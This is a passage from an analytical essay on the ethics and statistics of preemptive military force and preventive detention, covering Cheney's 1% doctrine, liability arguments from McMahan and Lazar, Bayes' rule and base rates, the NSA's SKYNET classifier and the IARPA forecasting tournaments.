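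Cheney's 1% was also the chance that someone was helping al-Qaeda, which is higher than the chance of an attack. If such help led to an attack one time in ten, the probability of an attack would be 0.1%, and the attack would have to be 2,000 times as deadly as the response to justify it.

Treating 1% as a certainty goes further than setting a low threshold. In the original example, a government that treated a true probability of 1% as 100% could accept a strike that killed 4,900 people, because it would expect to save 5,000 when the average number saved would be 50. The forecast would also become useless, because a 1% chance and a 90% chance would lead to the same response.

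In Cheney's defence, a response need not be military. In the Pakistani case, the US government sent the director of the CIA to Islamabad to press for answers. If a response kills nobody, S is zero and so is the threshold. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack is plenty to justify an investigation or a difficult diplomatic conversation.

One can also argue for giving extra weight to the worst outcome. Huntsman compares a sure $400,000 with an even chance of $1 million or nothing. The gamble is worth $500,000 on average, but he expects most people to take the sure money. A government might likewise accept a worse average result to rule out losing a city. But striking first could also end in catastrophe. In Huntsman's own example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he thinks an American air strike would probably have led to global nuclear war. When both choices could end in catastrophe, a government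 still needs to know how likely each catastrophe is.

### How many false alarms to accept

The lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued in *Preemption: A Knife That Cuts Both Ways* (2006) that governments already act on predictions of harm and should do so under explicit rules. Those rules would have to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Criminal law traditionally follows the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Dershowitz doubted that this ratio suits prevention, where a person who escapes might kill thousands.

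Either view implies a threshold. If a mistaken detention is ten times as bad as a missed offender, the state should detain someone only when the probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a mistaken detention, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Among people whose risk is right at that threshold, a well-calibrated system would lead the state to hold ten harmless people for each dangerous one. (This assumes that detention always works and that holding a dangerous person costs nothing.)

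Stating the ratio improves on Cheney's rule because people can argue about the ratio. But the ten harmless people are detained mostly for the benefit of others, and a ratio can't show that this is fair.

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), the philosopher Randall Dipert argued that the case for a preventive war grows with the probability of an attack, the harm it would do and the danger of waiting, as long as each is above some minimum. He gave no number for how probable the attack must be. He thought imminence mattered mainly as a rule of thumb, because people usually learn more as an attack gets closer. He thought a nation could attack now if it somehow knew for certain that an unjust attack would come in two years, had no other way to prevent it and would lose many more lives by waiting.

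Dipert also required a state to have good reason to believe that its past judgements from the same kinds of sources had usually been correct. This condition is useful for AI systems. If a new model put the chance of attack at 95% but had no track record on comparable questions, the government would have no good reason to trust the number.

He was more optimistic about technology. He argued that with satellites and intercepted communications, a government today may have better evidence that an attack is coming than governments once had that they had already been attacked, when the news came on a piece of paper that anyone could have forged. That is plausible for troop movements and weapons, but much less so for intentions. Even on weapons, Dipert thought it highly rational in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, which it did not. (He did not think this was clearly enough to justify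 the war.)

### What the target has done

Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who works on the ethics of killing, thinks no probability is enough by itself to make an attack just. The people attacked must be liable, meaning that because of something they have done, using force against them does not wrong them. In his view, people become liable by being responsible for an unjust threat, and being likely to pose one later is not enough.

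In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan compares two imaginary cases. In the first, you have an illness that will paralyse you in about a week. An enemy tells you he will kill you while you are helpless, and you find the plan worked out in his diary. The police don't believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him now, even though the attack is days away.

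In the second case, doctors find a combination of genes whose carriers have a greater than 99% chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. A five-year-old boy with this combination torments animals and bullies other children, but he has committed no crime. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life. But this would wrong him, so society would owe him compensation and would perhaps have to go to great lengths to make his life happy. The probability may well be higher for the boy than for the man with the diary, but the man, unlike the boy, has started to carry out a plan.

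McMahan allows for some preventive war. A state may be liable if it has already committed a wrong that increases the risk of a later attack, or if it is planning one. If Iraq had held illegal weapons in 2003, he thinks that might have been such a wrong. He also defends Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, partly because he believes it caused no casualties. Other accounts say the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, which weakens the example.

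Forecasts of distant attacks are especially hard to act on because the soldiers killed may not be morally liable to be killed. McMahan points out that armies have high turnover, so many of the soldiers killed in a preventive war would have had no part in the later attack. If conscripts serve for two years and the attack is four years away, none of the conscripts killed today would have taken part in it, even if the forecast is correct that their state will attack.

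Other philosophers think McMahan's requirement of responsibility is too restrictive. Victor Tadros argues this in *Duty and Liability* (2012), both for liability in general and for liability to be killed. Someone who holds a looser view would still have to explain what makes these particular soldiers liable. A forecast about their government does not explain that, and it gives even less reason to consider the children who live near the airfield liable.

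Seth Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2018) asks what someone who believes in strict duties should do when the facts are uncertain. Lazar argues for building duties into decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. He rejects the standard borrowed from criminal trials, which would permit killing only if the target is liable beyond reasonable doubt.

*Duty and Doubt* objects to cut-offs partly because they depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a government may ignore any danger below 1%. It must take a 3% chance of attack seriously. But if it lists attacks by land, sea, air and cyber separately, at 0.75% each, it may ignore all four. A forecasting system can have the same problem, since its probabilities depend on how someone words the questions.

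The higher weight on killing in the formula is one simple way to include a duty. Lazar adds that the weight should depend on the evidence. In *Risky Killing* (2017), a demolition worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, the chance that someone was inside was 1%, and in another, the worker had heard a voice and the chance was 80%. Lazar argues that the second killing wrongs the man more, even though he dies in both, because going ahead at 80% shows more disrespect for his life and leaves his safety more to luck.

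This means a better forecast could help justify a strike in two ways, by raising the probability of an attack and by lowering the threshold that probability must meet. Suppose the deaths count three times as heavily at a 50% forecast, where the victims may well be innocent, but only twice as heavily at 90%. In the original example, the threshold would be 1.2 at 50% and 0.8 at 90%, so the strike would pass only at 90%. The lower weight makes sense only for people who would be liable if the forecast were right, so it can't apply to bystanders.

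Lazar wants this theory partly because engineers already build artificial agents from probabilities and utilities. He warns that without a duty-based alternative, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists", meaning that they will judge acts only by their results, as in the unweighted formula.

### Why statistics may not be enough

Suppose 25 prisoners are in a yard, and 24 of them attack and kill a guard while the other hides. A camera shows how many took part but not their faces, so the chance that any given prisoner is guilty is 96%. Most people still think it would be wrong to convict one of them on that evidence alone, although they might convict on the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time.

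Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986) that good evidence of guilt must have a suitable causal connection with the crime. The witness remembers the prisoner's face because the prisoner was there, but the 96% has no such connection with any one prisoner.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) pointed to a different property, which philosophers call sensitivity. If the prisoner had been innocent, the witness would probably not have identified him, but the statistic would have been the same. They think this matters because a man who will face the same evidence whatever he does has less reason to obey the law. Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), argued that a jury must know the defendant is guilty, and that it can't know this if it can't rule out that he is the exception.

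Much of this applies to preemptive force, with some changes. Taken literally, Thomson's test would exclude every forecast, because a future attack can't cause evidence that exists today. But a decision to attack can cause both the orders that analysts intercept this week and the invasion next week. Intercepted orders are therefore much more like the eyewitness's testimony, while a forecast based only on how often similar regimes go to war is more like the 96% figure.

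The point about incentives may be even stronger between states. A government that faces a strike because it resembles past aggressors gains nothing by standing its army down and has a new reason to attack first.

However, a court can acquit if the evidence is too weak, whereas a person under attack may have to act at once. Suppose the guard is still alive and sees all 25 prisoners running at him. He knows that 24 want to kill him and one wants to help, but not which one. It seems he may defend himself against whoever reaches him first, although his evidence about that man is purely statistical. So a statistic too weak for a conviction can be strong enough for self-defence when there is no time to learn more.

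But the guard already knows that an attack is under way, and the statistic only helps him judge who is part of it. A government relying on base rates uses a statistic to decide whether there is an attack at all. It also usually has more than a few seconds, so it can look for better evidence. The guard is therefore a poor model for a preventive war, though a reasonable one for a crisis in which missiles may already be in the air.

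Preventive detention is closer to punishment. The detainee loses years of freedom, as a convict does, and the state has time to investigate or keep watch instead. Defenders of detention can answer that health officials quarantine people who have probably caught a disease, without accusing them of anything. McMahan uses the same comparison for the boy with the dangerous genes.

But quarantine usually lasts days or weeks, and a test can end it. A prediction based on a man's age, childhood and first arrest may never change, whatever he does in custody. Even if such predictions are rarely wrong, he has no way to show that he is an exception. The problem of statistical evidence therefore applies to detention almost as fully as to punishment. A state that detains people anyway should at least compensate them and give them regular chances to prove the prediction wrong.

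### A rule that every government could use

David Luban argued in "Preventive War" (2004) that a single preventive war might save lives, but a general permission to fight such wars might take many more. If two hostile neighbours are each permitted to attack the other because of what it might do later, each has more to fear and more reason to strike first. Luban made an exception for threats from rogue states, which he identified by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to do harm.

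McMahan shares the worry about abuse. He argues that most people in most countries think the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. The Bush administration based its case for attacking Iraq on weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and hostile rhetoric. McMahan notes that critics immediately found all three in the United States. A forecasting model that used the same three indicators would also flag the United States, unless its developers had excluded the country.

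Dipert disagrees that a general permission must lead to more wars, and cites game-theory simulations in which it did not. But a simulation's results depend on how often its players misjudge each other, and misjudgement is what Luban and McMahan fear. As a check, Dipert suggests that if a government can't persuade like-minded countries with their own intelligence services, that is strong evidence that its case is too weak. He thought that British, Italian, Spanish and Polish support for the 2003 Iraq war probably met this test. Since Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction, the test seems too easy to pass, perhaps because allies often share sources and assumptions. This problem would be worse if several governments used the same AI model.

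Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a stricter check in "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004). A government that wanted to use preventive force would present its evidence to the UN Security Council beforehand and accept an impartial inquiry afterwards, with penalties if its claims proved false. This would discourage governments from exaggerating. An inquiry could establish whether the alleged weapons existed, but not whether the attack would have come. A single case also could not show that a forecast of 60% was wrong, so the inquiry would have to examine the forecaster's whole record.

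### Whether forecasts weaken judgement

Neil Renic objects that even good forecasts could make leaders worse at deciding about war. He considers two traditional principles that seem suited to AI because they require estimates of probability. One is that a state should fight only with a reasonable prospect of success, and the other is that it should avoid limited strikes likely to escalate. Renic argues that a system that supplies these estimates will encourage leaders to treat war as an engineering problem and to stop asking what they are trying to achieve.

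Renic's best example is the 2011 intervention in Libya. A forecasting system would surely have predicted a quick NATO victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and it would have been right. But the country then fell apart, and slave markets appeared on its coast. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and misjudged how long the North Vietnamese would keep fighting. Renic also fears that people working with fast systems will develop a bias towards action. He cites reports that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a target that Lavender had marked before authorising the bombing.

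One reply is that leaders already rely on probabilities. A president who orders a strike because an attack is "likely" has judged that the chance is high enough, but nobody can check the accuracy of a judgement that was never written down. Renic himself calls the human record "dismal", citing wars that leaders started out of fear or revenge, and the Russian and Western experts who expected Ukraine to collapse quickly in 2022. If unstated human estimates are that bad, leaders do not protect their judgement by refusing to look at a tested forecast.

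The reply is stronger for some predictions than for others. Whether one state attacks another by the end of March has a fairly clear answer, so people can check a system that forecasts it. "Success" in Libya could have meant the fall of Gaddafi or a decent peace, and no amount of data would have settled which. In the formula's terms, Renic's argument is a good reason to distrust a machine's estimate of r, the good that a strike would do, and a weaker reason to distrust its estimate of p. His two recommendations fit this reading, because a government could follow both and still use forecasts. He wants to keep time for deliberation, and to test for the points at which people become unable or unwilling to overrule the system.

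Anthony Downey argues in *Algorithmic Predictions and Pre-emptive Violence* that algorithms "summon forth" the threats they are meant to find. Developers train them on images and records that people have already labelled as threatening, drawn from past conflicts, and design them to produce something a commander can act on. The result gives a strike an air of scientific authority. Downey cites an image classifier that mistook a plastic turtle for a rifle, and a Google service that labelled a thermometer a gun when a dark-skinned person held it.

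The worry about training data is serious, because a system trained mostly on hostile examples may overestimate the danger everywhere. The turtle is weaker evidence, since researchers had designed it to fool the classifier. Both examples also involve recognising objects rather than forecasting attacks. Downey overstates the case in calling the world "ultimately random and unpredictable", because he includes the weather, which forecasters predict every day with well-calibrated probabilities.

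His main historical example suggests that leaders don't need an algorithm to claim that there is a threat. After a US drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, President Trump wrote that Iran had attacked and the United States had hit back. The Defense Department said that Soleimani had been developing plans to attack Americans, and also that the strike was meant to deter future plans. These accounts differed on whether the attack had already happened, was being prepared or might be planned later. If officials had recorded a forecast before the strike, with a probability and a date, they would have found it much harder to change their story afterwards.

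## The mathematics of predicting rare attacks

A government that has set a decision threshold, whether 9% or 91%, still has to estimate how likely an attack is once a warning arrives. That probability depends on the warning system's error rates and on how rare attacks are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a warning system monitors 100,000 crisis-months, each a month of tension between two hostile states. One month in 1,000 ends in an attack. The system catches 90% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

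| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No attack | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the same result for any error rates. If b is the base rate, d the share of attacks that the system catches and f the false alarm rate, then

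precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here the precision is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. The same system's precision would be 48% if one month in 100 ended in an attack, and 91% if one month in ten did.

The system sounds an alarm before 90% of attacks, but an attack follows only 8% of its alarms. These figures are easy to confuse. An official who hears that the system "catches 90% of attacks" may think an alarm means an attack is 90% likely, and may order a strike that requires a probability of at least 40%.

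The alarm is still useful, because it raises the estimated probability of an attack from 0.1% to 8%, and a month without an alarm lowers it to about 0.01%.

Even if the system caught all 100 attacks, its precision would rise only to 9%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because harmless months outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

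### When a second warning helps

Suppose a second system with the same error rates checks the 1,089 months that the first one flagged. If its errors are independent of the first system's, it sounds an alarm in 81 of the 90 months that end in an attack and in about 10 of the 999 that don't. The precision is then 81 out of 91, or about 89%. But a government that waits for both alarms misses 19 attacks instead of 10.

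Independence means that when the first system is wrong about a given month, the second is no more likely than usual to be wrong about that month. This condition is hard to meet. If one system mistakes a large military exercise for an invasion because of satellite photographs of tanks, another that uses the same photographs will probably make the same mistake. An opponent who stages false preparations could also fool both.

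Suppose the second system repeats 800 of the 999 false alarms and 86 of the 90 true ones. The precision is then 86 out of 886, or about 10%, barely better than with one system. Each system by itself could still catch 90% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. Someone has to check how often they are wrong together. An informant on the adversary's general staff could add much more than another look at the photographs, even if he were less reliable overall, because he might know that the exercise was not preparation for an attack.

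### Good scores without warnings

Some common measures of accuracy make a useless system look good. In the example, a system that never sounds an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. The warning system catches nine attacks in ten but is right only 99.0% of the time, because it makes 1,009 mistakes (999 false alarms and 10 missed attacks).

The Brier score has a similar weakness. If attacks happen 1% of the time and a forecaster always says "1%", the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the score is

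0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099

That is lower than the 0.0175 that counted as very good for three forecasts earlier, but this forecaster never warns of anything.

A fairer test compares a system with that constant forecast. With a 1% base rate, an attack would follow 48% of the warning system's alarms and about 0.1% of its months without an alarm. A forecaster who gave those two probabilities would score about 0.0057, which is 42% lower than the constant forecast's 0.0099. So the Brier score can show that a warning system is useful if people compare it with a baseline.

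The Brier score is less helpful for errors in very small probabilities. If the true chance of an attack is 1% and a forecaster always says 0.1%, the average score is 0.00998, less than 1% worse than if the forecaster had always said 1%. That error would matter a great deal to a government that acts at 1%, as Cheney wanted. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the same error would make it about 25% worse.

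### How many cases a small probability needs

Suppose a government wants to show that the chance of an attack in a given kind of month is below 1 in 1,000. If the chance were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no attack in n independent months would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. After 3,000 such months without an attack, the government can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Missing data as data* gives the general rule, called the rule of three, and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event does not occur in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n.

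Observing one border for 3,000 months would take 250 years. Watching 50 borders for five years produces the same number of months, but those months are not all independent, because consecutive months can belong to the same crisis and a regional war can cross several borders at once. If one attack occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,750 months.

Estimating the system's error rates takes as much evidence. For 90% of alarms to be true in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show that the rate was below that, testers would need about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. They can at least find harmless cases, but they need real attacks to measure the share that a system catches. If a system caught nine of ten past attacks, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

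### Choosing the comparable cases

The base rate depends on which past cases count as comparable, a group that statisticians call the reference class. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, used every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of 303,814 such cases, 1,042 were at war, or 0.34%. (One large war among many countries adds many pairs, so the number of separate wars was much smaller.)

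Most of these pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, had little to do with each other, so researchers often keep only "politically relevant" pairs, such as neighbours or pairs that include a major power. King and Zeng call this reasonable, but point out that restricting the data this way changes the question being studied.

The choice of reference class can also change the probability of war after an alarm. Suppose there were 30,000 relevant pairs, and 900 of them were at war, a base rate of 3%. With the warning system's error rates, an alarm would mean a 24% chance of war if the reference class were all pairs, and 74% if it were only the relevant ones. A government that wanted to strike could choose the relevant pairs to get the higher figure.

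But the 74% figure holds only if the false alarm rate is still 1% among relevant pairs, and it probably would not be. A system can achieve a low false alarm rate partly because most cases are easy. Suppose that in the original example, 90,000 of the 100,000 months were so quiet that the system never sounded an alarm. Leaving them out raises the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. But all 999 false alarms remain among only 9,900 harmless months, so the false alarm rate rises to 10%. The precision is still 90 out of 1,089.

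A narrower class can also contain too few cases. Crises between nuclear-armed neighbours in which one side has mobilised may be the best comparison for a new crisis of that kind, but there have been only a handful. No formula determines how to weigh the relevance of cases against their number. Forecasters can at least state which class they used, measure the error rates within it, and show how the forecast changes with another reasonable class.

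### Corrections for rare events

King and Zeng also showed that logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, underestimates that probability when the event is rare. The data contain many peaceful cases but very few wars, and those few probably don't include the wars that seemed least likely beforehand. As a result, the model sets the boundary between war and peace too far towards the obvious wars.

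For a simple model with one explanatory variable, they give this rough approximation of the bias in the model's constant term:

bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / (n × π × (1 − π))

Here n is the number of cases and π is the average probability of the event. When events are rare, the bias is close to −0.5 divided by the number of events. With 100 attacks in 100,000 months, the bias is about −0.005, which lowers the estimated odds of an attack by half a percent. With one attack in 1,000 months, the bias is about −0.5, which lowers them by nearly 40%.

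The number of attacks in the data matters more than their rarity. By the rule of thumb in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012), 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, but 2,000 events in 100,000 are not, even though the rate is 2% in both.

King and Zeng's method removes the bias, then usually raises the estimate a little more to allow for uncertainty about the model. For example, if chances of 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.5% are equally plausible, their average is about 0.2%, twice the middle value. These adjustments can be large compared with the risk. In simulations with 20,000 cases, of which 0.15% were events, the largest gap between corrected and ordinary estimates averaged 1.8 percentage points.

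A different correction matters when developers train a model on a balanced set of cases. Since wars are scarce and peace is plentiful, it is efficient to collect every war and only a sample of peaceful cases. King and Zeng estimate that this can save as much as 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. But a model trained this way will greatly overestimate the risk unless someone corrects for the sampling. The correction divides the model's odds by

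((1 − τ) / τ) × (y / (1 − y))

where τ is the true share of cases that are attacks and y is their share of the training data.

Suppose developers use all 100 attacks from the example and 400 of the harmless months. Then τ is 0.001, y is 0.2, and the divisor is about 250. If the model gives a 50% chance of attack, the corrected chance is about 0.4%. Developers who skipped the correction would report the risk as 50%. The correction also requires them to estimate τ, so the result still depends on the reference class.

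### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had most of these problems with SKYNET, a program that scored phone users in Pakistan on how closely they resembled couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains the program's slides, dated June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA searched about 55 million phones using 80 measures of how people travelled and used their phones.

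The analysts had seven known courier phones. They trained a classifier on six of them and a sample of other phones, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none of their users were couriers. When they set the threshold to catch half the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%. After they added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%.

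Among 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18% means 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% means 4,400. The slides don't estimate how many couriers there were. If there were 500, each with one phone, the better version would flag 250 of them, and about 5% of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers. With 100 couriers that share would be about 1%, and with 5,000 it would be 36%.

The error rates are uncertain. The 0.008% false alarm rate is eight phones out of 100,000, so with sampling error alone, the number of false alarms among 55 million phones could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The 50% catch rate is much less certain because it comes from seven phones. If the classifier found four of the seven, it might find anywhere from about 18% to 90% of all couriers.

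Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the program on similar grounds. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he objected, correctly, that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the model. He added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. The analysts partly avoided this problem because, according to the slides, they held out each courier phone before testing on it. But the seven phones may have belonged to people in the same network, who could resemble each other more than they resembled an unknown courier.

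In the program's favour, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. That is good evidence of discrimination but much weaker evidence of precision, because people under surveillance were not necessarily couriers, and the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency. The slides also don't show what the other 479 people were.

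The highest-scoring phone on the route between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. He already had a watch-list number, so officials had apparently listed him before SKYNET scored him (The Intercept, 2015). His high score is understandable, because a journalist who meets al-Qaeda's leaders may well travel and use his phone as a courier does, and the classifier could detect that behaviour but not the reason for it.

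Nobody outside the government knows whether these scores led to any strikes. The NSA declined to say how it used them. Its former director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but he did not say that SKYNET supplied those records. Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued over an alleged kill list. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claim in 2018 because Zaidan had not shown a plausible link between SKYNET and such a list. Kareem's case ended when the government invoked the state secrets privilege, according to Techdirt.

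Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says that SKYNET probably didn't choose targets alone, and that analysts and commanders more likely used such scores along with other intelligence. If so, the best reply to the arithmetic above is that nobody would act on all 4,400 false alarms, because analysts look only at people whom other evidence has already singled out.

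Whether the reply is right depends on how independent the other evidence is of the classifier. Suppose there are 500 couriers, and analysts first narrow the 55 million phones to a pool that contains 90% of the couriers and 1% of everyone else. The base rate in the pool is about 90 times the original. If the evidence used for narrowing is independent of the classifier, only 1% of the classifier's 4,400 false alarms end up in the pool. But if that evidence comes from similar phone records, the people the classifier wrongly flags are also especially likely to be in the pool. The last row below assumes that 80% of them are.

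| Phones considered | Base rate | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 million | 1 in 110,000 | 250 | 4,400 | 5% |
| Pool chosen by independent evidence | 1 in 1,200 | 225 | 44 | 84% |
| Pool chosen by similar phone records | 1 in 1,200 | 225 | 3,520 | 6% |

The two pools have the same base rate, but in one of them nearly all the alarms are still false. An informant who saw a man deliver a letter could provide independent evidence. Another set of slides, from The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents, lists the courier models beside other analyses of travel, contacts, SIM swapping and phones that users often switched off. This suggests that at least some of the NSA's other evidence was of the similar kind. Many of those analyses could have flagged Zaidan for the same innocent reason, his work.

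To learn which row was closest to the truth, the NSA would have had to test the classifier on people who had passed the earlier filters and turned out to be harmless. The leaked tests used random phones instead. Even a precision of 84% would only be the chance that a flagged person was a courier, not the chance that he was about to attack anyone. As Just Security notes, belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make a person a lawful target.

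## What intelligence forecasting tournaments found

Forecasts of political events are easier to check than SKYNET's scores, because the public usually learns whether a war began or a government fell. But US intelligence agencies kept no systematic record of how often their forecasts came true. Around 2010 they started funding tournaments in which thousands of people gave probabilities for such events.

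### Why agencies began to keep score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did better than undergraduates, but even the best of them did much worse than the better statistical models. They also tended to be overconfident, and specialists forecast their own subject no better than experts from other fields did.

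Tetlock tested the experts under difficult conditions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) later acknowledged in *Judging political judgment* that results were worst for long-term forecasts, often of five years or more, and among people who held strong theories and did not feel accountable for their answers.

The agencies had also failed badly themselves. In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, their joint assessment for the US government, they expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. The invading forces found no such weapons. Mellers and Horowitz, in *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, describe how such blame affects analysts. After the attacks of September 2001, critics accused analysts of missing connections in the evidence, so they became readier to see a threat. After Iraq, critics accused them of seeing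 too many connections, and they became less ready to see one. Changing the threshold for an alarm in this way only trades missed attacks for false alarms and does not improve discrimination.

The Iraq estimate also led the agencies to adopt written standards for good analysis, but it is hard to tell whether a report meets them. *Better Together* describes a test in which 15 trained raters applied the standards to 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, although averages across several raters were consistent. A well-reasoned report can also turn out to be wrong. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) urged the agencies to score forecasts against outcomes, and reported that many people inside the agencies preferred to rely on critical reviews. Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out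 in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that without scores, nobody could say whether the Iraq estimate was typical of the agencies' work or an unlucky exception.

### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme in June 2010. Its forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams from universities and industry recruited thousands of participants, who answered about 100 questions a year, according to *ACE Forecasting*, a US government account. The teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. The benchmark was the plain average of a control group's forecasts.

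The intelligence agencies chose the questions. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers whenever they liked.

The evaluator averaged each question's Brier score over the days it was open, then averaged across questions. This method can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe, as the research consultancy Arb (2022) notes in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Suppose a question stays open for at most two days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day, a 20% chance of happening on the second, and a 60% chance of not happening. An honest forecaster would start at 40%. But if the event happens on the first day, the question closes and the first forecast determines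 the whole score, whereas otherwise it determines only half. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is therefore 50%. Questions about whether an attack will come by some date have the same form, so a government that wants honest probabilities of attack should score them differently.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *ACE Forecasting*, after two years it had improved on the benchmark by about 70%, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. IARPA has put the lead at "more than 50%" elsewhere. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 86.2% of the project's daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but always answering "no" also does well on that measure when most of the events don't happen. The improvement over the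 control group is better evidence, because both groups faced the same questions.

### What the Good Judgment Project tested

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments the project ran inside the tournament. In the first year, the project randomly assigned forecasters to receive no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability. The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone, work alone but see others' forecasts, or work in teams that discussed the questions online.

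At the end of the year, the project named the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
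|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, probability training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone scored 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. In the middle weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%, and working in a team cut it by about 18%. The effect of training was small, but the training took only 45 minutes. Trained teams did 28% better than untrained individuals, and superforecasters did 51% better.

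The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret, because it combines selection, teamwork and effort. They updated their forecasts more often, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 for ordinary teams, and people chose which questions to answer. But if their first-year results had been luck, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and they did not. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that the best forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded in their thinking, and spent longer deliberating.

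Most groups were well calibrated, but forecasters were overconfident when they claimed certainty, which matters for decisions about preemptive force. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to a failure to update forecasts.

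The project then combined the individual forecasts with an algorithm. It gave more weight to forecasters with better records and to recent forecasts, and then extremised the result, meaning that it pushed the average away from 50%. Suppose three people each think a coup is 70% likely, one because soldiers have not received their pay, another because the cabinet has split, and the third because a general has sent his family abroad. Their average is 70%, but anyone who knew all three facts would be more confident. A standard formula for the adjustment is

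t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average, t is the adjusted forecast and a is a number above 1 that fits past results. If a is 2, then 70% becomes 84% and 30% becomes 16%.

The adjustment makes sense if the three people have different evidence. If they all read the same newspaper article, it only makes the combined forecast overconfident. The adjustment could also determine whether a government uses force. If the threshold for a strike were 80%, the adjusted forecast would meet it and the average would not, even though no forecaster had changed their mind. A leader who receives a combined forecast should therefore know what the average was before the adjustment.

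### Comparisons with professional analysts

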